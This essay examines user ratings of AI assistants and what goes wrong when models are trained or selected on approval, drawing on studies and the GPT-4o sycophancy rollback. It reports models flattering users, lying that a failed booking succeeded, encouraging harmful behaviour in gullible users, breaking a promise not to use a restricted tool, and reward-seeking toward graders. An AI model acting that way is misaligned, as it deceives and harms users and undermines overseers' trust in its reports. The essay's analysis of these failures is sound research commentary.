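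A study of back pain by Pham and colleagues (2009) comes closer. According to Fenton and colleagues, it found that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services such as advanced scans. The multitask argument predicts this if patients like scans they don't need. But practices that link pay to satisfaction may also differ from others in other ways. A stronger test would introduce satisfaction bonuses at randomly chosen practices and then measure both satisfaction and unnecessary scans.

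The effect of rewarding satisfaction probably varies with the task. Listening carefully can please the patient and help the doctor find the right diagnosis, so a bonus for satisfaction could improve both. Agreeing to an unnecessary antibiotic pleases the patient but worsens their care, much as a sycophantic AI assistant pleases users with worse answers. Fenton and colleagues cite research showing that patients can remain satisfied without getting what they asked for if the doctor addresses their concerns, but such conversations take longer. The same bonus might therefore improve care at a clinic with half-hour appointments and worsen it at one where doctors have ten minutes per patient.

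## Who presses the feedback buttons of an AI assistant, and under what pressure

Patients and students usually receive a survey, while users of an AI assistant typically see thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response, and most press neither. Those who press one are under less social pressure than people who rate drivers or hosts, but they are so few that their ratings are a poor guide to what other users thought.

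### How few responses get a rating

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied how Google's software developers used a coding assistant the company provides to them. It covers nine weeks in spring 2025 and a random sample of 372 developers who had made more than ten requests. They sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 responses, or 0.6%, in about 120 conversations, or 2%. Since 120 conversations can involve at most 120 people, at least about two-thirds of the sample never pressed either feedback button.

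UberX passengers in Chicago rated 29.8% of their trips, about 15 times the share of conversations with an AI assistant that Google's developers rated. Nam and colleagues think developers have too little reason to interrupt their work to give a rating. The general public may rate assistants more often, since the developers were professionals in the middle of a task.

When so few people respond, a small change in who presses the buttons can change the score a lot. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 responses, of which 8,500 are satisfactory. Users press thumbs-up on 0.4% of the satisfactory responses and thumbs-down on 1.6% of the others, so the developer receives 34 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 59%. If frustrated users start rephrasing their requests and press thumbs-down only half as often, approval rises to 74%, although the responses are no better.

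### Complaints in conversation, approval in private

Because ratings are so scarce, developers also look for implicit feedback in what users write next. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each message. They left out the first message of every conversation, because the user had no response to react to yet, and could assess tone in 67% of conversations. Of all messages, about 75% were neutral, 7% negative and 1% positive, and the rest were opening messages. Tone therefore gave the researchers a signal in 8% of messages, more than 13 times as many as the buttons did.

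Two of the researchers checked 50 messages from each category and agreed with 85% of the negative labels, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. Mistakes among the neutral messages could matter most because there are so many neutral messages. If a quarter of them really expressed satisfaction or frustration, those messages would make up about 19% of all messages, more than twice as many as the software found.

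Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from two public collections. One was WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and the other came from the site now called Arena. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, which was rarely positive. The rate is much higher than at Google partly because Liu and colleagues counted any sign that a response had fallen short, including a polite request to label the axis of a chart. Another reason is that earlier researchers had already found feedback in each of the Arena conversations.

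Private reactions look very different. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person used one of 20 models, without knowing which, for two everyday tasks of up to ten minutes each. A button under every response let them record a reaction that the assistant would not see. Participants were told to write where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, and warned that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes.

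A language model then sorted the reactions into five categories. Explicit affirmation made up 72.2% and partial satisfaction 3.4%. The rest were complaints about relevance (11.9%), presentation (6.4%) or scope (6.1%). Explicit affirmation ranged from about 55% to 82% across models. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, was among the highest in a group that also included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so affirmation reflects more than capability. Small differences between models mean little, because each model had only about 50 participants, who chose their own tasks.

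These percentages come from written comments by paid participants, not from thumbs-up ratings. Someone who thinks "fine, that's useful" may count as affirming a response without caring enough to rate it. The percentages are also shares of the reactions people wrote, not of all the responses they read. The conversations contained 17,058 messages and participants wrote 10,174 notes, including their reasons for sending messages, so at least 40% of messages had no note.

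Users keep much of their dissatisfaction to themselves. In the same conversations, Jin and colleagues found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in users' private notes but only 450 in their messages. Users mostly went on to extend the task whether they were satisfied or not, so a developer who treats a continued conversation as a sign of approval will misread many unhappy users.

This resembles the online labour market where employers criticized freelancers in private and praised them in public. But those employers answered two direct questions about the same work, whereas a user's next message isn't an evaluation. Users may have left out their complaints because typing the next instruction was quicker, not out of kindness.

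### Retaliation and sympathy

Fear of retaliation kept some eBay buyers from complaining, but it should be weak here because AI assistants don't publish ratings of their users, though none of these studies tested this. Some users may still worry about who will see a rating stored with their conversation. Google's developers, for example, were rating a tool that their employer had built.

No individual driver or freelancer could lose work because of a thumbs-down, either. Rao reports in *A systematic investigation of why P2P services are rated higher* that customers feel more empathy for a person offering a service than for a business, and that this makes them overlook minor faults. An assistant run by a large technology company should benefit less from this leniency.

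Experiments with customer-service bots fit this explanation. According to *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (2023), customers rated a service lower when a bot provided it. University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to humans or chatbots and told some of the chatbot users that they were dealing with a human. People's beliefs about the provider affected their ratings. But the lower ratings for bots could reflect prejudice as easily as a lack of sympathy. Still, a bot that answered every question much faster than a human received higher ratings than the human did.

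In the model by Filippas and colleagues, raters hide bad work only if the reflected cost is greater than the benefit of honesty. If a thumbs-down causes the user no guilt or trouble, even a tiny benefit makes honesty worthwhile. But the model doesn't include the effort of leaving a rating, and a user won't press either button if that effort is greater than the benefit. Users of AI assistants therefore have little reason to rate dishonestly or to rate at all.

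### Politeness toward a machine

People can be polite even when a bad rating would harm nobody. They tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people treat computers the same way. A text-based computer taught participants some facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance on that same computer, on an identical one elsewhere or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings. The effect also appeared with computers that spoke, but each experiment had only 30 participants.

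Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people. In the original experiment, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. In the new one, both averaged 5.7. A similar experiment with a humanoid robot also failed to find the effect.

Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to technology that is still new to them. The participants may instead have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both. That would explain why both scores were close to the higher score from the original experiment, though the two groups of participants may have had different standards.

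If novelty makes people more polite to machines, they may still be polite to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts this because chatbots are an emerging technology and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer, but this is a prediction, not a test of ratings. Customers do rate products higher when a human-like chatbot asks for the review than when they fill in an ordinary form, but they are rating the product, not the chatbot.

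The messages at Google don't suggest much politeness, since negative ones outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. But a developer has to type a correction to get a better response and gains little by typing praise, so the ratio doesn't show how the same person would answer a request for a rating. A better test would randomly vary who asks. The assistant could ask some users directly whether it had helped, while others answered the same question on a separate page. If politeness matters, ratings should be higher when the assistant asks.

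### Being asked, and choosing to answer

Asking for ratings could affect them more than politeness does. On Steam, a prompt brought in mostly positive reviews, and ThoughtTrace hints that asking users of AI assistants might do the same. People paid to react mostly approved, whereas spontaneous feedback in other conversations was mostly negative. But the tasks, users and measures also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from being asked.

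The timing of a request for feedback could matter too. In ThoughtTrace, explicit affirmation rose from 67% of reactions early in a conversation to 79% later. Jin and colleagues suggest that users became more satisfied as the assistant got closer to an acceptable response. Some dissatisfied users may also have given up sooner, as players who dislike a game may quit before Steam asks them for a review. Either way, a developer who asked only at the end would collect higher scores than one who asked throughout.

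If Google had asked for feedback later in conversations, it might have reached less satisfied users. Conversations with a negative average tone had about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral. Nam and colleagues interpret length as a sign of struggle. But the way conversations were classified may explain part of the difference. A conversation counts as negative if it contains a single negative message and no positive one, and a long conversation has more chances to include a negative message.

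Selection bias is the pressure with the clearest evidence, at least in that almost everybody gives no rating. Its direction is harder to establish, because the users who press a button could be unusually delighted, unusually angry or simply in the habit of giving feedback. Comparing the 200 rated responses at Google with the unrated ones would help, but the tone of messages can't settle the matter alone. Only 32 responses had both a rating and a follow-up message that was clearly positive or negative. The ratings and messages tended to agree in these cases, which is reassuring about the buttons but doesn't show how the users who gave no rating felt.

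Praise can also come from people a developer would rather not please. Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to praise, requests that led to criticism, and randomly chosen requests, taking 1,000 of each kind from each collection. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests. In the Arena conversations, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training and used praise to encourage it to continue.

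WildChat's users seem to have praised the assistant for better reasons. Their praise tended to follow clear, demanding requests, which scored higher for quality than requests that drew criticism or were chosen at random. Thanks can therefore be a sign of good work on one site and of a successful attack on another. These comparisons depend on software that, in complete conversations, found only 36% of the feedback the researchers identified by reading them.

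### Whether users' standards are drifting

These studies of AI assistants can't show whether thumbs-up rates have inflated the way freelancers' ratings did when employers lowered their standards. Google's data cover nine weeks, and ThoughtTrace collected each person's reactions in a single short session. Even a long record of thumbs-up rates would not be enough, because the models have improved and new kinds of users have joined.

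On the labour market, scores rose while raters' standards fell, but the standards of AI users may not drift in the same direction. Filippas and colleagues attributed the inflation to raters' reluctance to hurt freelancers, which should be weaker when no individual's livelihood is at stake. Users may instead become stricter as they get used to better models. If so, the thumbs-up rate could stay constant even as the models improve.

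Developers could measure the drift by keeping a fixed set of old requests and responses and asking comparable groups of users to rate them each year. A rise in approval of the same responses would be rating inflation in the strict sense, while a fall from, say, 80% to 65% would mean that users had become more demanding. The test would work best for tasks such as editing a letter, because old answers about current events would get worse ratings for being out of date.

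### What users know that the model doesn't

Despite these problems, user feedback can contain information that a model cannot work out for itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this with 2,000 flawed answers, which they made by planting four kinds of error in good answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. For example, they swapped cause and effect or removed the condition that stops a database command from deleting every user.

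The researchers asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user complaint. Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, fixed 86.3% of the errors without a complaint and 95.6% when the complaint explained the solution. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved from 42.7% to 77.9%. The researchers also tried vaguer complaints on a smaller set of answers, where Qwen3-8B did slightly better overall.

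| What the complaint told the model | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down is at best like the second row. It can help a model find an error, but less than a written complaint does. A real thumbs-down may be even less useful, because every complaint in this experiment was correct, while a real user may be mistaken or just dislike the tone.

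Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used 1,000 written complaints from real conversations. They first removed complaints that reflected only one person's needs, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later wanted it to be vegan, which left only 47.9% of them. With the remaining complaints, the stronger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases, up from 70% without them, and the smaller model in 53%, up from 26%.

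The results for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. The researchers counted an issue as resolved if an AI judge decided that the new response had addressed the complaint. A model that has seen the complaint has an advantage on this test, and giving in to a user who was wrong would count as success. The judge also agreed poorly with human annotators, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

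The experiment with planted errors provides better evidence that users can supply something the models lack. Gemini 3 Flash also had to choose between a corrected answer by the smaller model and one that still contained the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint. A model that can't find a mistake when writing is apparently also more likely to miss it when judging.

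### Why an earlier study found the feedback noisy

Liu and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2025. They took responses that users had complained about and had a stronger model write two replacements for each, one from scratch and one using the original response and the complaint. In the Arena conversations, a reward model preferred the complaint-based replacement only 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint.

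Liu and colleagues also trained a model to incorporate what users had complained about, and described the results as mixed. The model improved on MTBench, a test of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges for such disappointing results. In real conversations where only the response written with access to the complaint fixed the problem, their own AI judge preferred that response just 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the smaller one. Judges often favoured better style over corrected substance. The jump from 19% to 48% in the earlier study fits this explanation, because the reward model's choice depended heavily on whether it had information about what the user wanted.

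But the two studies also made different comparisons. In the 2026 experiments, both versions started from the same flawed response, so the complaint was the only difference. In the 2025 study, the version with the complaint also started from a weaker model's response, while the other version started fresh. A poor first draft may have held the stronger model back, even if the complaint was useful. The 2026 study didn't train any models, so its findings may not explain the mixed training results.

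Jin and colleagues trained a model using the dissatisfaction they had found in ThoughtTrace. On Arena-Hard, the test based on requests from Arena, a small model's style-adjusted win rate rose from 22.5% to 43.6% when the model learned from responses rewritten in light of users' messages, and to 48.1% when the rewriting used their private reactions. The reactions may have been more informative than the messages, but they also revealed more than twice as many unsatisfactory responses to learn from.

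All three studies used complaints, not praise, to improve responses. A complaint can point to a missing detail or a wrong assumption, but a thumbs-up doesn't identify what the user liked or whether the response was correct. The evidence that user feedback contains something models lack therefore supports reading complaints much more than it supports rewarding a model for every thumbs-up.

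## What happens when a model is trained or selected on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is the best-known case of training on user approval going wrong, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Results from two of Meta's chatbot products and some controlled experiments provide clearer evidence.

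### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update included the thumbs signal, changes to how the model handled memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

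OpenAI called this an early assessment. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. It did not publish the weights or a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. It is also unclear how new the signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from 29 April, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so perhaps only their use as a separate reward was new.

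Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said that this decision was wrong.

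Approval was therefore used twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. An A/B test that counts thumbs ratings and usage can't reveal that a model is winning approval in the wrong way, because such a model does well on those measures.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

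A New York Times investigation gives a more critical account. According to The Decoder's summary, the version known internally as "HH" won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than the testers' doubts.

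The thumbs signal can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people having "incredible conversations" with the chatbot. According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in its use of feedback. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 system card* reports significant progress in reducing the problem. OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update, which it says cut unsatisfactory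 responses to people in distress by 65–80%. With GPT-5.1, it added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its pre-release safety tests.

Neither of OpenAI's statements about the April update commits the company to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its promise about long-term satisfaction depends on how it measures satisfaction. If return visits count, HH would have scored well on that too. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

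### How much weight a compressed signal carries

A developer can give approval more influence than intended by changing the scale of the scores. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly or give an agreeable wrong answer. An expert would score the correct answer 1.0 for quality and the wrong one 0.4. Users can't check the facts, so accuracy is a credence quality for them. The chance of a thumbs-up is 0.90 for the correct answer and 0.95 for the wrong one.

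If approval has weight w, the reward is

(1 − w) × quality + w × approval.

The correct answer scores 0.6 higher on quality, and the wrong one scores 0.05 higher on approval. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the wrong answer wins only when 0.05w > 0.6(1 − w), so w must be over 92%.

Reward signals often come on different scales, so a developer might first divide each by its standard deviation across many responses. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for quality and 0.05 for approval. The correct answer now leads by 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 on quality, while the wrong one leads by 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 on approval. The wrong answer wins if approval has more than two-thirds of the weight.

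| Weight on approval | Winner with raw scores | Winner after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| 80% | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| 95% | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

At 80%, the same users and answers produce opposite results. A compressed signal has little influence before scaling because nearly every response scores about the same. Dividing the signal by its spread gives it the influence its weight suggests, but adds no information about quality. The division also magnifies errors, turning an error of 0.03 into 0.1 for the quality score and 0.6 for approval.

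The example also shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. If the developer adds a thumbs signal with 40% of the weight, the correct answer still wins. It also wins if the developer instead adds a signal for return visits with 30% of the weight, even if that signal favours the agreeable answer as strongly as the thumbs signal does. If the developer adds both, they have 70% of the weight and the wrong answer wins. OpenAI's updates could have looked good separately and failed in combination in this way, though the company has not published enough to check.

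In some training methods, the size of a response's lead makes no difference. If the model writes several responses and the developer trains it on whichever scores highest, a lead of 0.05 on approval has the same effect as a lead of 0.5.

### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would receive one. They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more closely associated with people still using the chatbot in their second week. People who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it, so the association doesn't show that responses that get hearts make people stay.

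They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. Helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. Meta gave the versions to randomly chosen users and recorded the reactions to at least a million prompts for each.

| | Weight on hearts: 0 | Weight: 0.1 | Weight: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
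| Average predicted heart score | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training increased the number of hearts users gave by 28%, but hearts are so rare that this means about 280 more per million responses. The gain came mainly in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

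It also began saying goodbye too often. Users tend to give a heart when ending a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Goodbyes and hearts had both followed from pleasant conversations, but the training taught the model to say goodbye without having one first.

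The 16% figure that Han and colleagues give for the loss of helpfulness means little because the zero point on this kind of scale is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena also uses, a response that scores d higher on this scale has a 1 / (1 + e^−d) chance of being preferred. If the gap of 0.25 were the same for every request, annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but modest loss.

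Accuracy is a greater worry. The researchers found that their heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Their main comparison of the three versions didn't measure accuracy separately, so it can't show whether the extra hearts came with fewer correct answers.

The predicted heart scores spanned a very narrow range and rose by only 0.007, while helpfulness fell by 0.25. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and training favoured the best-scoring of four candidate responses, so on the heart prompts a tiny lead in the predicted heart score was probably enough for a response to be favoured. If Meta had instead added up the weighted scores, the loss from helpfulness would have been about 0.175 and the gain from hearts about 0.002, so training should have avoided this trade-off.

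### Why another Meta team kept thumbs out of the main reward

A team at Meta working on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger became more sceptical of user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The team wanted to increase engagement, measured by how regularly people used the product and how much they used it when they did. The main reward in training came from a preference model trained on paid annotators' choices. The team also trained models to predict user behaviour, including whether someone would press thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

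In a small study, predicted thumbs-up scores closely matched the preference model on which versions were better, and they tended to rise from version 7 to version 12. Yet Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because the model being trained could raise them without improving its responses.

One reason is that when an assistant asks a useful clarifying question, users often give no rating until they receive the final answer. The predictor learns to associate approval with long, concrete answers rather than questions, so training on its predictions would discourage the model from asking what the user meant.

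Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The predictor then attributes the thumbs-up to flattery that merely happened to be nearby. Nie and colleagues compare this with ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it also resembles the way hearts encouraged goodbyes.

The share of positive ratings also differs by task, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose users rate 100 responses of each type and give a thumbs-up to 95 of the role-play responses and 70 of the images. A predictor that recognized only the task, and guessed when both responses came from the same task, would rank a randomly chosen liked response above a randomly chosen disliked one 72% of the time. It would look fairly accurate without having learned anything about quality. Han and colleagues report 85% on the same measure for their heart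 predictor. Hearts also cluster in certain kinds of conversation, so some of that accuracy may come from recognizing the kind of conversation.

Earlier turns cause a similar problem, because a user who has enjoyed the conversation so far may approve of a mediocre reply, and one who is already annoyed may reject a good one. The predictors gave the user's earlier mood too much weight relative to the response they were meant to score.

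Version 12 was the team's clearest failure. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta A/B tested version 12 with users, how regularly people used it hardly changed, and how much they used it fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had also started using far more emojis.

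Nie and colleagues cite this failure as a reason not to optimise user signals directly. But in their fuller account they attribute it to overfitting, meaning that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they don't give the weight of predicted thumbs-up in that version's reward. Version 12 is therefore strong evidence against optimising a learned reward too far, and weaker evidence about thumbs ratings in particular. It also casts doubt on the earlier agreement between the two kinds of model, because the upward trend in predicted approval continued up to the version that failed with users.

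GPT-4o and version 12 failed in different ways. Users who tried the GPT-4o update in testing apparently liked it, but their approval was a poor guide to what was good for them. Training raised version 12's predicted score but did not win real users' approval. An A/B test caught version 12's failure, but such a test is much less likely to catch a failure like GPT-4o's.

The team still used predicted thumbs-up and continuation as additional scores in rejection sampling, where the developer generates several responses to a request, picks the highest-scoring one and later trains the model to imitate it. The user signals can only help choose among responses that existing models already write. This limits how much one round can change the model, but the limit is weaker over many rounds. Han and colleagues also selected from the model's own responses, four at a time, and after thousands of steps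 the goodbyes still appeared.

### Simulated users who are easy to mislead

Before either Meta study appeared, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what would happen if some users rewarded harmful behaviour (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on responses that simulated users had approved or disapproved of. Another language model played the users.

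In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users talked about problems such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage the behaviour when that earned approval. These habits emerged within a few rounds of training, although the original model's behaviour had been almost entirely acceptable in most of the scenarios.

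In one experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and give them harmful encouragement, while treating the rest appropriately. The researchers report that this also happened when the descriptions didn't directly call the users gullible.

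Average approval would hardly reveal such a change. Suppose approval stays at 90% among ordinary users but rises from 50% to 95% among the susceptible 2%. The overall rate rises from 89.2% to 90.1%, which a developer would record as a small improvement. The change didn't show up in standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity either, where the model scored no differently than before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations was more effective in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant instead began to discourage users from booking, which was subtler.

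Because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of harmful advice, the experiments can't show how many real people would do so. They do show that a model can learn to identify such people even when they are rare. They also show a risk specific to users' ratings. A paid annotator usually judges someone else's conversation, so the model has no clues about that annotator and can only learn what pleases annotators on average. But a user who gives a rating has often just told the model about their own worries and beliefs. A memory of past conversations would give the model even more clues, which may be relevant to OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

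### Following the grader instead of the user

A model can also behave well in training because it has learned what earns reward from the grader, the process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what users want, this model looks the same as one that tries to help them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart, using models from OpenAI.

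They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If A and B are the two styles, the measure is

gap = (use of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (use of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

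A model that uses A 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second has a gap of 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users' preferences has a negative gap, and one that follows neither preference has a gap of zero. The two preferences need to conflict because a helpful model with information about only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

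Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, whether the grader was set against users or OpenAI's leadership. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less.

A version of the experiment that tested honesty had starker results. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports how often the model broke its promise.

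| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage of training | 40% | 24% |
| Later stage of training | 87% | 9% |

The later model was more honest than the earlier one when the documents said the grader valued honesty. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that further training had improved its character.

The grader in these documents was an automatic scorer of code, and the experiment didn't include a model trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The results also come from unreleased stages of a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Still, they suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to whatever it expects to earn a reward. If predicted approval is part of the reward, such a model might learn to pursue approval even when that conflicts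 with the user's request, but nobody has yet tested this with the same method.

### How a model resembles a salesperson

The car salesperson who begs for a perfect survey and the model that says "bye, sending love" are both responding to a score that can rise without better service. The former sales manager turned buyers away because he expected terrible surveys, and the booking assistant avoided bad ratings in much the same way, by talking users out of their trips.

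But unlike the salesperson, a model need not know what it is doing. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can consistently earn high rewards without reasoning about the reward or having any concept of it. Meta's chatbot could learn to say goodbye without any plan to collect hearts. This makes it hard to copy a policy like Enterprise's, under which staff who manipulate surveys can lose their jobs. That threat works because employees understand which behaviour is forbidden and can decide against it.

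Williams and colleagues also looked at the reasoning their trained model wrote before responding, which usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its response, so this is poor evidence for or against intent, though it might look like self-deception in a person. The model in the o3 experiments is more like the salesperson, because its behaviour did depend on what it had learned about the grader.

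A model also gets far more practice than a salesperson, so training can pick up advantages far too small for any employee to notice. Suppose one way of closing a sale earns a perfect survey 90% of the time and another 95%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, a salesperson would need about 220 surveys for each approach, and collecting both sets at seven surveys a month would take more than five years. Han and colleagues trained for roughly 10,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, choosing among four candidate responses for each example, or about five million candidates in all.

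Nearly all of that practice is against a predictor rather than people. A salesperson who begs too much sees the buyer's irritation, but a model in training receives only the predicted score, which can keep rising after real users would have lost patience, as version 12's did.

A car buyer who gives in to a salesperson's pleading for a high rating still gets the same car. But when a model earns approval by agreeing with a mistaken user, the user gets a worse response and may act on it.

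Finally, a salesperson's tricks affect only that person's customers, while a developer usually gives the same model to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the April update, according to OpenAI. Users of the same model don't necessarily experience the same fault, because the model can treat them differently, as the experiment with susceptible users showed. But sharing one model does make a fault easier to undo. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas car manufacturers have failed for decades to stop salespeople from begging for tens.

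## Repairs that have been tried, and their counterparts in AI training

Restoring the old GPT-4o removed a sycophantic model but didn't improve the ratings that may have helped produce it. Platforms have tried for years to fix their own ratings, with mixed results. Airbnb's scores barely changed when it hid reviews until both guest and host had written one, and the online labour market's private scores began to inflate once they counted toward a public score. Other repairs change the question raters answer or how the platform uses their answers. Some of these have worked better, and most have a counterpart for AI assistants.

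### Words instead of numbers

If raters give five stars to any acceptable work, they have no higher mark left for excellent work. Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested whether verbal labels could restore the distinction in the same labour market where Filippas and colleagues had found inflation. For 90 days in the summer of 2018, the market added an optional private question to the form that clients fill in after a job. It randomly assigned each client to one of six versions of the question or to a control group without it. The verbal versions offered two negative answers, one neutral and three positive.

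| Question | Lowest and highest answers | Mean, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating in numbers | 0; 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating in adjectives | "Terrible"; "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Comparison with expectations | "Much worse than I expected"; "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |
| Comparison with other freelancers | "Worst Freelancer I've Hired"; "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
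| Same comparison, with a note that the answer won't affect the freelancer's score | Same | 3.78 |
| Same comparison, with the answers in random order | Same | 3.46 |

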